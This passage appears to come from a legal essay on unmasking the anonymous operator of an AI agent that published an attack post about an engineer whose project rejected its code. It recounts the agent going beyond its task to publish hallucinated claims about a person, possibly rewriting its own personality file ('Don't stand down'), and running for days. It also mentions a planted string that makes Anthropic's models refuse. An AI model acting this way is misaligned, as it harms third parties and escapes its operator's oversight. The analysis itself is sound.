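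Shambaugh's best chance of a defamation claim is the post's hallucinated details. One that was specific, false and damaging to an engineer's reputation could support a claim even if the rest of the post was opinion. He would have to identify it and swear that it was false. Both Shambaugh and The Decoder call the attack defamatory, but no court is known to have ruled, and a prima facie case looks doubtful on the published material.

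Under the good faith test, he would probably get the name anyway. He has a sincere complaint, and he cannot sue without it.

A court that required prima facie evidence would probably refuse the subpoena unless he could prove one of those details false. The poster in *Krinsky* stayed anonymous despite using harsher words.

*Dendrite* would be harder still to satisfy, because a strict judge might also ask for proof of harm. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, generally where someone had linked directly to its blog. That shows the attack persuaded people, but not that he lost work or money because of it, and he has written that his public reply had worked "for now". He also suffered when Ars Technica, a technology news site, falsely attributed AI-generated quotations to him, but that was the site's fault, and its reporter apologised publicly.

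*Dendrite*'s notice step might also have failed. The agent could have told the operator about a message concerning a subpoena, and the operator could have instructed it, as usual, to respond without asking.

### How each explanation changes the operator's position

If the agent acted alone, the attack did not express the operator's own message, so the operator has only a weak claim to anonymity as its speaker. The operator has a stronger claim as the writer of the later statement, which gives their side of a public controversy. An order to identify the agent's operator would also reveal who wrote that statement.

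Their fault would then be carelessness. They told an agent to blog often, discouraged it from checking with them and gave it a file it could rewrite. If they wrote "Don't stand down" themselves, a hostile reaction to rejection was easier to foresee. If the agent added the line, they could say they had not expected it, though the file also included an instruction to tell the agent's user about any changes. They could cite another line, "Don't be an asshole", as a precaution, but it was vague and evidently did not work.

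The operator's conduct in the six days after the attack looks worse than their conduct that night. Once the agent reported the reaction, the operator knew something had gone wrong, even if they had not yet read the post. They could have read it, taken it down or stopped the agent, but they chose to leave the agent running, and they were responsible for that choice whoever wrote the attack.

If the operator directed the attack, they would have an author's full claim to anonymity, as Marsh's former employee does. They would also be responsible, as an author is, for any false statement in it, and their public denial would be a lie. A human posing as an agent would be in much the same position.

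The more the operator directed the agent, the stronger their claim to anonymity and the more likely they are to be at fault. Their statement that the agent acted alone weakens both. None of the explanations solves Shambaugh's main problem, which is that an opinion is not a false statement of fact, whether a person ordered it or software produced it.

If a judge treated him as a public figure in the debate about AI and open-source software, he would also have to prove actual malice, which would be very hard against an operator who had not read the post. The interviews he gave afterwards should not make him a public figure, because the attack created the publicity.

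### What a canary or an escrowed name would have changed

The agent was a good target for a canary. It checked GitHub for mentions of itself on a schedule and kept working for days after the attack, so GitHub's staff could have put an invented reference number in a reply and expected one of the agent's models to read it. Finding that number in any model vendor's logs would have led to a customer account.

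The closed request was a bad place for the reference number, though, because many other people were reading the page. Shambaugh asked several chatbots to research the incident and found that they often broke off, which he attributed to their safety filters. Two commenters offered a different explanation. People had posted a string all over the agent's pages that makes Anthropic's models refuse to continue. If those commenters are right, text planted for the agent had reached Shambaugh's chatbot sessions. GitHub would have done better to plant the reference number in an obscure project where the agent had also submitted code.

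An escrowed name would have outlasted the connection logs. But an operator who gave the agent separate accounts and spread its work across vendors would probably not have registered voluntarily, so GitHub would have had to require it. Even then, Shambaugh would probably not have obtained the name from an escrow that required a prima facie case.

The escrow could have been more useful for passing on messages. Shambaugh had asked the operator to get in touch and explain which model the agent used and what its personality file contained, and he later asked them to stop the agent. He got most of this within about a week without learning who the operator was. A registry with a verified phone number could have delivered his first message on the day of the attack, and a cooperative operator could have stopped the agent that evening.

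His claim seems to lack a false statement of fact, and neither method would have supplied one. A court would also still have had to decide how much supervision a careful operator owes to strangers.

### The clues Shambaugh kept to himself

Shambaugh found a few clues that narrow down the operator's location and demographic. He decided not to publish them, writing that he didn't think "a witch hunt is productive".

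Someone who unmasks an account privately doesn't have to show any evidence first, warn the suspect or limit who sees the name. The guess may also be wrong. Shambaugh tried to infer the operator's time zone from when the agent was active, but concluded that the pattern mostly reflected the American users it was answering. One of his readers traced the agent's profile picture to Mary Jane Rathbun, a zoologist who studied crustaceans and died in 1943. If the picture had shown a living stranger, that person might have received the anger meant for the operator.

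His restraint may also have got him better information. He had offered to let the operator stay anonymous, and they came forward with the personality file, which someone afraid of exposure might have deleted. But nobody can question an anonymous operator about the file, which could be incomplete or invented.

Another victim might have published the clues. A strict legal test does not prevent this and could encourage it, since a plaintiff who loses the motion still has any clues they found themselves. A judge could reduce the temptation by accepting such clues under seal, for example as evidence that the operator lives in the United States, and by having GitHub forward the plaintiff's questions. Other people could still look for the operator, because Shambaugh has posted the account's activity data for anyone to download and a court order addressed to him would not bind strangers who study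 it.
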